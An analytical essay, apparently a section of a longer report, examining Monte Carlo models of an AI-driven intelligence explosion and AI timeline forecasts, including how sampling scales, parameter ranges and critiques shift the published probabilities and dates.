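Doubling *S* doubles the labour, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*p*. The exponent *p* is usually well below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and because they also need compute for experiments. Meanwhile, improvements get harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^*β*. Progress speeds up if *p* is larger than *β*. The ratio *r* = *p*/*β* is called the returns to software research, and it gives the doubling-time rule:

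$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{current doubling time} \times 2^{\,p\,(1/r\,-\,1)}$$

With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 2.4, each doubling of software takes 11 percent less time than the one before. With *r* at 0.6, each takes 15 percent longer, and with *r* at 1, the doubling time stays the same.

Without a limit, the rule would make software infinitely good in a finite time whenever *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume a limit to how good software can get. They subtract the same amount from *r* at every doubling, so even a run that starts with *r* above 1 eventually slows down, and progress stops when *r* reaches zero at the limit.

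The program needs only a few lines of code and four inputs:

| Input | Range | Median | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 | 8 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 | Flat |
| Parallel-labour exponent, *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |

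Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled about every 3 months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days.

### Where the ranges come from

Davidson and Houlden compared several methods of estimating the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers were asked directly how much such a workforce would help, and their answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When the same five estimated the sources of the speed-up one at a time, the figure was 28. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

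The distance to the limits involves more guesswork. They measure it in factors of ten of training efficiency, and count each factor of ten as a year of recent progress. They estimate that the first fully automated researchers will learn 100 to 1,000,000 times less efficiently than a human in a lifetime, which gives 2 to 6 factors of ten. They then list ways software could surpass human learning. For example, better data might help by a factor of 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm by 3 to 30. Multiplying all the upper guesses gives 14 factors of ten beyond human learning, which they cut to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. The lower guesses give 4. Adding these to the 2 to 6 needed to match human learning gives the range of 6 to 16.

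The exponent *p* is the product of two guesses, 0.6 for the duplication of effort and 0.5 for the importance of labour compared with compute. The range for *r* has the most evidence behind it and the most influence on the results.

### What the runs show

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

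These percentages apply only if the scenario occurs, so they don't include the chance that AI never automates all of the research, that a government or company stops the process, or that better software stops producing more capable AI. Davidson and Houlden consider constant compute a conservative assumption because a real company would probably keep buying chips.

They also tried two variants. In the first, companies have to train each new AI from scratch, which uses up some of the gains in software, but this hardly changed the results. In the second, AI takes over the research gradually, starting from today's systems. Because this simulation begins earlier, they raised the range of *r* to between 0.57 and 5.1 and the distance to the limits to between 9 and 19 years. The share of runs with at least 3 years of progress in one year was 59 percent, almost the same as before, but the share with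 at least 10 years rose from 18 to 32 percent. They attribute the increase to the more aggressive ranges, and say that their conclusion holds in both variants because 10 years of progress in one is still "somewhat unlikely", which is true at 32 percent.

### Sampling *r* on another scale

The pace of software progress initially accelerates in every run with *r* above 1. With log-uniform sampling, the share of such runs is

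$$\frac{\ln(3.6/1)}{\ln(3.6/0.4)} = \frac{1.281}{2.197} = 58\%$$

This is the source of the figure of about 60 percent behind the statement that progress will probably accelerate. If the analyst samples *r* flat over the same range, the share is (3.6 − 1)/(3.6 − 0.4), or 81 percent. But the doubling-time rule uses 1/*r*, which ranges from 0.28 to 2.5, and sampling that quantity flat would give (1 − 0.28)/(2.5 − 0.28), or 33 percent. Climate sensitivity and its feedback parameter raised the same problem.

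We can estimate what this does to the published result. Software provides half of AI progress and doubles every 3 months, so a year of overall progress corresponds to 8 doublings, and three years to 24. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the limit is 11 years, or 88 doublings, away. Following the rule one doubling at a time shows how large the initial speed-up must be for some 12-month period to contain 24 doublings:

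| Returns *r* at the start | Initial speed-up needed for 3 years of progress in one |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 36 (above the sampled range) |
| 0.8 | About 18 |
| 1.0 | About 8 |
| 1.2 | About 5 |
| 1.5 | About 2 |

This table is an exploratory result, and it does not depend on how the analyst samples *r* or the speed-up. Almost any speed-up in the range is enough if *r* starts at 1.5 or more, and none is enough if *r* starts at 0.7 or less.

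Combining these thresholds with a log-uniform initial speed-up gives the approximate share of runs with at least 3 years of progress in one year:

| How the analyst samples *r* | *r* above 1 | At least 3 years in one (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 58% | 57% |
| Flat in *r* | 81% | 80% |
| Flat in 1/*r* | 33% | 33% |

The approximation keeps *p* and the distance at their medians, yet with log-uniform sampling it comes within a percentage point of the published figure. That figure is therefore nearly a restatement of the share of runs with *r* above 1. The scale used to sample the initial speed-up matters less. With *r* log-uniform, sampling the speed-up flat would raise the figure to roughly 65 percent, and sampling the initial doubling time flat would lower it to roughly 50 percent.

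The share of runs with *r* above 1 also depends on the end points of the range. With log-uniform sampling, doubling the upper limit to 7.2 raises the share from 58 to 68 percent. Halving the lower limit to 0.2 instead reduces it to 44 percent.

### Which distributions fit the evidence?

Davidson and Houlden have a good reply to part of this. They estimated a median of 1.2 for *r* and then set the bounds at a third of that and three times that, rather than starting with a range and looking for a neutral distribution over it. Sampling *r* flat from 0.4 to 3.6 gives a median of 2, and sampling 1/*r* flat gives a median of 0.72, so neither matches their estimate.

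If we keep the median at 1.2, half of the runs are above it, and the share with *r* above 1 is 50 percent plus the share between 1 and 1.2. If the lower half of the runs is flat in *r* between 0.4 and 1.2, a quarter of that half lies above 1, and the total is 63 percent. If the lower half is flat in 1/*r* instead, the total is 55 percent. So once people agree on the median and the lower bound, the choice between these two shapes changes the total by only about 8 percentage points.

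The median is therefore the number to debate. Davidson and Houlden reached it by adjusting, in several steps, an estimate from a study of computer vision by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. The last column shows the share of runs that would have *r* above 1 if Davidson and Houlden had stopped at each step and kept the bounds at a third of the median and three times the median.

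| Step | Median *r* | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from computer vision | 1.4 | 65% |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 | 97% |
| Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning | 4 | 100% |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | 100% |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | 1.7 | 74% |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 | 58% |

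Some of these steps rest on data, and others are rough guesses. The model uses a factor of 2 for the value of greater capability, because toy experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Changing only this factor to 1.7 would give a final median of 1.02 and a share above 1 of 51 percent. Changing it to 2.5 would give 1.5 and 68 percent, and removing the adjustment would give 0.6 and 27 percent.

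In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* would be between 1 and 2 if they counted only improvements that make AI cheaper to run, and conclude that it is still fairly likely to be above 1. But they make only two adjustments in this check, leaving out the deductions for constant compute, fixed hardware and the loss of easy improvements, which together cut the main estimate from 4 to 1.2.

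### Sampling *β* instead of *r*

Another appendix discusses an objection to the sampling. The model draws *r* and *p* independently, but *r* is defined as *p*/*β*, so each pair of draws determines *β*. Since *p* and *β* describe more basic features of research, it might be better to draw them independently and calculate *r* from them.

Davidson and Houlden defend their choice by arguing that the best evidence concerns *r*. Researchers can observe how fast the inputs to AI research have grown and how fast software has improved, and the ratio of those growth rates estimates *r*. If the ratio is 2 and somebody decides that *p* is larger than they thought, they should also raise *β*, so that *p* and *β* still agree with the observed ratio. Davidson and Houlden add that a better procedure is surely possible but wouldn't change the conclusions much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the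 parameter values.

We can test this. Their ranges for *p* and *r* imply that *β* lies between 0.15/3.6 = 0.042 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose the analyst samples both *p* and *β* log-uniformly. *β* then spans a 36-fold range, and *r* is above 1 whenever *β* is below *p*. Because the logarithm of *p* averages ln 0.3, the share of runs above 1 is

$$\frac{\ln(0.3/0.0417)}{\ln 36} = \frac{1.974}{3.584} = 55\%$$

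That is only 3 points below the original 58 percent, so the headline would hardly change. The same calculation for *r* above 3.6 gives

$$\frac{\ln\big(0.3/(3.6 \times 0.0417)\big)}{\ln 36} = \frac{0.693}{3.584} = 19\%$$

There were no such runs before. By symmetry, another 19 percent now have *r* below 0.4, and *r* ranges from 0.1 to 14.4. The share of runs with *r* above 2 rises from 27 to 36 percent. The runs that fit 10 years of progress into one year mostly have high returns, so the 18 percent figure would probably rise by several percentage points.

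So the claim that the procedure matters little holds for compressing 3 years of progress into one, but less well for 10. Davidson and Houlden's reason for sampling *r* directly is still convincing. Drawing *β* independently gives 38 percent of the runs a value of *r* that they had already ruled out on the evidence. Sampling the more basic inputs would be better only if the evidence were about those inputs.

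### Is the forecast too precise?

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, list "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations, and take at most one significant figure of the results seriously. They identify the distance to the limits as the most uncertain input.

One critic in an online discussion thought that these warnings still understated how crude the estimates were. The critic asked why better data should improve learning by at most a factor of 300, and not 3,000 or 3 million, when known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The critic also worried that casual readers would see equations and a simulation and assume that evidence supported the ranges, particularly since the stated aim in the paper's introduction was to evaluate "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be.

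Davidson replied that the model was simple and its assumptions easy to see, so leaving out the simulation would only have made the reasoning harder to check. He said an earlier draft had more warnings, which reviewers found excessive. But he agreed he had probably underestimated the uncertainty about the limits. He removed the word "exactly" and added a statement that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results.

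He also tried a wider range after another reader questioned the upper limit. Raising it by 6 factors of ten, from 16 to 22, barely changed the chance of 3 years of progress in one year, but it raised the chance of 10 years by about 10 percentage points, from around 15 percent. A run can't produce 10 years of progress if the limit is less than 10 years of progress away. That is true of 40 percent of runs when the distance is sampled evenly from 6 to 16, but only 25 percent when the range extends to 22. The estimate for 10 years therefore depends in good part on the upper limit, which is the limit with the least evidence behind it.

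I think the critic is right about the 18 percent, but Davidson has the stronger argument about the 57 percent, which comes from inputs that people can at least investigate. Even one significant figure overstates the precision of the 57 percent, though, because replacing one adjustment factor of 2 with 1.7 or 2.5 moves the result by up to 10 points.

Davidson and Houlden also kept some assumptions the same in every run, including that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, although less and less efficiently. This means setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider other values in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the elasticity is below 1, constant compute caps effective research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only under conditions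 so favourable that a constant number of human researchers would also have been enough. Davidson and Houlden call their assumption important, but because they didn't vary it, the 57 percent doesn't include the chance that it is wrong.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer estimates of the returns are also close to the dividing line. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments need proportionally more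 compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

Those estimates describe a world in which AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself now. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

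They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests. On this scale, the effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

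To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably well below the threshold over this period. They think the loop is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

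This calculation uses single values where Davidson and Houlden used ranges, but its inputs are no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all kinds of software improvement. If we use that instead of threefold and keep the other inputs the same, the return to research becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the contributors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

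*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) again uses Monte Carlo simulation, but with a different model. The model separates two kinds of progress that Davidson and Houlden combine in *S*. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute must cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both.

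| Kind of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's draws. This figure doesn't account for the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments prevents an explosion, because the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli considers the 49 percent less important than what drives it. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

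Reporting the results by fifths lets readers weight each fifth according to their own beliefs. For the overall share to be 49 percent, the three middle fifths must average about 53 percent. Someone who gives the slowest fifth a 40 percent chance and divides the remaining 60 percent equally among the other four would put the probability of an explosion at 0.15 × (3 × 53 + 85), or about 37 percent. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so readers can reasonably disagree about those weights.

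## Forecasts and exploration in AI timeline models

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI. Timeline models forecast when AI will reach that point, or an earlier one such as the automation of all coding. The best-known timeline models are Monte Carlo forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years.

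The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models that started from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and gave 2050 as the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the speed-up from automated AI research and gave 2040. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates AI systems' performance on tests.

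### From intervals to dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement behind the story's dates, forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, and is cheap and fast enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast.

Their simpler method uses METR's time horizon measure. An AI's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the AI completes successfully 80 percent of the time. At the time, the best public model had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters had to judge how long the horizon must become, how fast it doubles, and whether the doublings speed up.

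They stated most inputs as 80 percent intervals, and the program turned each interval into a log-normal distribution. They chose 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time, with a median of 4.5. They disagreed much more about the required horizon. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years, with an interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Lifland set it so high partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real projects, such as working without clear feedback. He gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45 percent that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent that each takes 10 percent more.

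We can work out what these choices imply at the median doubling time. The table shows the months needed to get from 15 minutes to each forecaster's median threshold, counting 2,000 working hours to the year:

| Time taken by each doubling | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 29 | 37 |
| The same | 45 | 73 |
| 10% more than the last | 71 | 168 |

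The threshold matters a lot if doublings stay constant or slow down, and much less if they speed up. (The table leaves out the later adjustments, such as AI speeding up its own development before it reaches the threshold.)

Lifland put more trust in a second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that test and real work, such as handling huge codebases. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own inputs for the same model. Adding up the medians for the seven gaps gives about 33 months of progress at the 2024 pace for Jurkovic, about 43 for Lifland and about 75 for FutureSearch.

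Lifland and Jurkovic also drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one gap proves hard to cross, the others probably will too. Any two gaps then both land in their top tenth in about 4.7 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. This improves on drawing every input separately, which would have made very late dates look too unlikely.

| Median year for a superhuman coder | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
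|---|---|---|---|
| From the gaps model | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| After adjusting for other factors | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |

The bottom row shows each forecaster's actual belief. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters say they added about a year mainly because governments might intervene, companies might stumble, and companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. The simulation includes none of these possibilities, so even the people who chose its inputs didn't take the share of runs as their probability.

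### A curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the supplement in June 2025. The main target was the curve with accelerating doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, *n* doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}\ \text{months}$$

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median of 2035.

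Lifland replied that the inputs depend on each other. Someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also assign a lower chance that doublings are already speeding up, because the case for a speed-up is stronger at long horizons. In a May 2025 update, he made that chance rise with the horizon.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The past data can't tell us which curve to use, so the weights on the curves come almost entirely from judgement.

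The critique found a similar problem with RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation didn't use it. Instead, the forecasters entered their own dates, based on the curve and other considerations. They see nothing wrong with adjusting a fit by judgement, but agreed that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly.

The AI 2027 team replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They now think they should have given accelerating doublings a probability above 45 percent. By their definition, an AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which it can reach in finite time only if the doublings speed up. They also argue that very long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years takes less new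 ability than extending it from 1 minute to 2.

The argument from infinity is weaker than it looks. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted in April that METR's measure counts how often an AI succeeds, whether or not a human would have done better. If success keeps getting rarer as tasks get longer, even a very superhuman AI has a finite horizon. If the horizon eventually becomes infinite, we can infer little from that about how fast it grows between an hour and a year, the range that determines the date.

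titotal had complained that the 10 percent figure carried no uncertainty. When Lifland added some, his median moved by only about a month. A better model of how research gets harder moved it by 13 months in the time-horizon method. There was also a bug in the formula for how much AI speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 when the forecasters had intended 1.87. Fixing this added about 9 months.

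After all the corrections, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The original 80 percent interval, 2025 to 2039, contained the new median. But its width reflected only uncertainty about the inputs, since every run used the same faulty formula.

### Robust plans and law school

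titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such models, and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. This is close to the case for robust decision making. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply from another reader, praised the technical work but found titotal much too confident about this conclusion.

The AI 2027 team's best argument uses the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The costs come early and the benefits arrive over a whole career, so the choice depends on how soon AI might replace lawyers. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is acting as if it were far away, and one who avoids long commitments is acting as if it might be near. Appealing to "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the choice either, because it is compatible with very different probabilities. Spreading the probability evenly over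 the next 1,000 years gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade, while giving even a little weight to AI executives' expectations would produce a much higher figure.

This shows that the student needs some idea of the probability, but not necessarily a full distribution of dates. Comparing a rough estimate with a break-even probability can be enough. If law school is worth it unless AGI has more than a 40 percent chance of arriving before graduation, a student who is unsure whether the chance is 5 or 20 percent can enrol either way.

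The critique ended with a graph of six possible futures for the time horizon, each with a story about which past data to trust. In one, the horizon passes both forecasters' thresholds in mid-2026. In another, it grows at its long-run historical rate and passes one threshold in 2031 and the other in 2035. In a third, it levels off at 10 hours and never reaches either. titotal endorsed none of the curves and said they weren't equally likely, so the graph is a small exploratory ensemble. The AI 2027 team liked it and said it would have fitted well on their own blog.

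### One input in a model with 33

The AI Futures Project replaced its supplement with a new model in December 2025. The model first forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and then forecasts how AI progresses from there to better research judgement and finally superintelligence. It still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI that speeds up AI research. The project says only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, which visitors to the website can change.

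With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the earlier model's median, and later corrections to that model moved its median in the direction he had guessed.

In an April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He made other changes too, and his median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If each doubling of task length takes a constant four months, the shorter task accounts for a little over 6 months of this shift of roughly a year and a half, because going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. A judgement about what task length is enough can therefore move the forecast date by half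 a year without any change in how fast AI is improving.

Other inputs can move it much further. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, and that the one for how much easier or harder successive doublings get could change the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's note therefore drops time horizons and uses eight inputs. In its model, the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as software and computing power improve. People do the remaining tasks, so their work goes faster by a factor of

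$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

In METR's timeline model, the ratio of all tasks to the tasks AI does not do is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99 percent of them. Each input has a triangular distribution between two bounds that METR describes as educated guesses, and the median date for 99 percent automation falls in 2032.

METR's note also reports something closer to an exploratory result. One input, which ranges from 1.5 to 4.2, measures how slowly better AI turns into more automation. Changing this input alone pushes the median date to 2036 only if it is above 3.6. At 3.6, AI must become 37 times as efficient to go from doing 50 percent of the tasks to doing 73 percent.

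The share of runs beyond 3.6 depends on the shape and range of the input's distribution. If the triangle peaks in the middle of its range, about 10 percent of runs lie beyond 3.6. A flat distribution over the same range would put 22 percent there. METR mentions that one researcher, David Rein, prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2, and a triangle over that range would put 16 percent there. Evidence about the input itself, such as yearly measurements of how much AI speeds up real research, would help show whether progress will be slow without settling which distribution to use.

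The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) combines three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, with each author choosing how much weight to give each method. This extends the Monte Carlo approach from inputs to methods, which seems sensible given how heavily the model depends on one extrapolation. The update also takes into account that companies must train new systems before they benefit from better software, which makes very fast progress after full automation less likely.

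### Exploratory work on AI so far

A 2026 project proposal on the discussion site LessWrong listed many AI scenarios, war games and probabilistic forecasts, but its writer had seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance. It proposed building an open model that would generate tens of thousands of futures, using software such as the EMA Workbench, and that policy institutes could adapt. In one example, China blockades Taiwan, and what an institute should recommend might depend on whether the chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

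The proposal adds plans for changing course when certain warning signs appear. Its author acknowledged that governments may keep these signs secret until it is too late to prepare, and that institutes that all build on one model could make the same mistakes. The author also didn't know whether any institute had time to use the proposal. The ensemble is still only an idea, and there are no runs to examine.

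Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, where Bankes and Lempert developed exploratory modelling. They advise governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think they should prepare for early AGI in the same way. Even so, someone has to judge roughly which scenarios are plausible.

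They also make two suggestions that suit an exploratory model well. The first is that planners decide in advance which observations would make them rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. The second is that forecasters answer conditional questions, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether a policy would change that chance.

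In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European policy institute, published *The future of AI*, which presents five written scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. The institute chose them for diversity as well as plausibility, so that policymakers could test policies against them.

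Suppose a government wants to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data and progress stalls. In one ending, open models keep AI cheap and widely available. In the other, a last huge training run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open model, and hackers remove that model's safeguards and use it to launch a wave of ransomware. Supporting open models works well in the first ending but makes the second worse. After reading both, the government can ask what it would need in place, such as better cyber defences, before backing open models.

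However, ten endings can represent only a few of the possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI. If each had only two settings, there would be more than 33 million combinations. A computer could sample these, but a team of writers has to rely on its own sense of which ones are interesting. The Centre also lists "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" as a takeaway, but this judgement about likelihood can't come from the scenarios themselves.

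### A boundary instead of a date

A small exploratory model of the time horizon needs only a starting point, a doubling time and a threshold. In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours. If the doubling time stays constant at *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is

$$16 \times 2^{\,t/d}\ \text{hours}$$

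Over 36 months, a doubling time of 4 months gives nine doublings and a horizon of about 8,200 hours, or four years of work. A doubling time of 7 months gives about 565 hours, or three and a half months of work. METR's data support both rates, since the long-run average is roughly 7 months and recent growth has been faster.

Instead of asking which is more likely, we can ask how fast the doublings must be to reach a given threshold in time. Solving for *d* gives

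$$d = \frac{36}{\log_2(\text{threshold}/\text{starting horizon})}$$

The table shows the longest doubling time, in months, at which the horizon reaches each threshold within 36 months. The middle column uses METR's reading. The right-hand column assumes the true horizon was twice as long, since METR gave only a lower bound. The left-hand column uses the horizon at 80 percent reliability, the level Lifland and Jurkovic chose. They report that METR found 80 percent horizons to be about a fifth as long as 50 percent ones, which gives a starting horizon of 3.2 hours.

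| Task length required | Start at 3.2 hours | Start at 16 hours | Start at 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (160 hours) | 6.4 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| 6 months (1,000 hours) | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

With a starting time horizon of 16 hours, someone who thinks an automated coder must handle one-year tasks should expect one by May 2029 if the doubling time is 5.2 months or less. With a three-year threshold, the doubling time has to be 4.2 months or less. Kokotajlo's change of threshold therefore affects whether to expect an automated coder by that date if the doubling time is 4.5 or 5 months, but not if it is 4 or 7 months.

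The table attaches no probability to any of its cells, and assigning probabilities would bring back the problem of scale. With a one-year threshold and a start of 16 hours, 39 percent of runs reach the threshold in time if the analyst samples the doubling time evenly from 4 to 7 months, but 53 percent do if the analyst samples the number of doublings per year evenly over the same range. In both cases, a run reaches the threshold in time if its doubling time is no longer than 5.2 months.

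An official could also use it to answer a conditional question of the kind that Sarma and colleagues recommend. If a policy lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 6, the one-year threshold would come after 42 months instead of 28, a delay of 14 months. The official could weigh that delay against the policy's cost without knowing the probability of either doubling time.

The boundary depends on the assumption that titotal and the AI 2027 team argued about, that each doubling takes less time than the last. If doublings start at 7 months and each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon after 36 months is about 1,850 hours, more than three times the figure for constant doubling. If they start at 4 months with the same speed-up, it is about 60 million hours, or 30,000 years of work, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. A fuller exploratory model would also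 vary the rate of speed-up and show how the boundary moves with it.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. After one more year, the horizon would be 128 hours with a 4-month doubling time and about 52 hours with a 7-month one, and METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure either value. According to the table, a policymaker should watch the doubling time, but at present nobody can do that well at the lengths that matter. RAND's warning sign of software projects lasting several weeks might help. A two-week project takes 80 hours, which the faster trend reaches about 9 months after May 2026 and the slower one after about 16. Testing this would require someone to fund tasks of that length.

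### Comparing the practices

| | AI Futures Project | Time-horizon boundary | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the ranges? | Each forecaster, from data and judgement | The analyst, but readers can choose any row or column | The authors choose factors and stories |
| What shape do they have? | In the 2025 supplement, mostly log-normal, with weights on growth curves | None | None |
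| What do readers get? | Median dates, intervals and probabilities | The doubling time that separates early from late arrival | Five scenarios with ten endings |
| What can people score later? | The probabilities, if their conditions hold | Only whether doubling was constant | Individual events, but no probabilities |
| What can a policymaker do with it? | Compare a probability with a break-even value | Decide what to measure, and estimate what a delay would buy | Look for policies that fail in some endings |

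Scoring forecasts is more useful here than it was for climate projections because some of the dates are close. At the end of 2027, people can score the probabilities that Lifland's time-horizon model gave for a superhuman coder by then. If there isn't one, the original 55 percent gets a Brier score of 0.30 and the corrected 30 percent gets 0.09. If there is, the scores are 0.20 and 0.49. One event can't show who forecasts well, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But the forecasters also made many smaller predictions about earlier developments. In the August update, they estimate that progress is 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* described. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the story places in March 2027 would arrive between about May and December of that year.

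That comparison tests the story's pace, which was never the forecasters' median. The forecasts' conditions also make them harder to score. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow AI down, and the August forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a company pauses its training runs and the automated coder arrives late, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong or the pause caused the delay. FutureSearch's overall forecast of 2033 included the chance of government intervention, so people could still score it after a pause.
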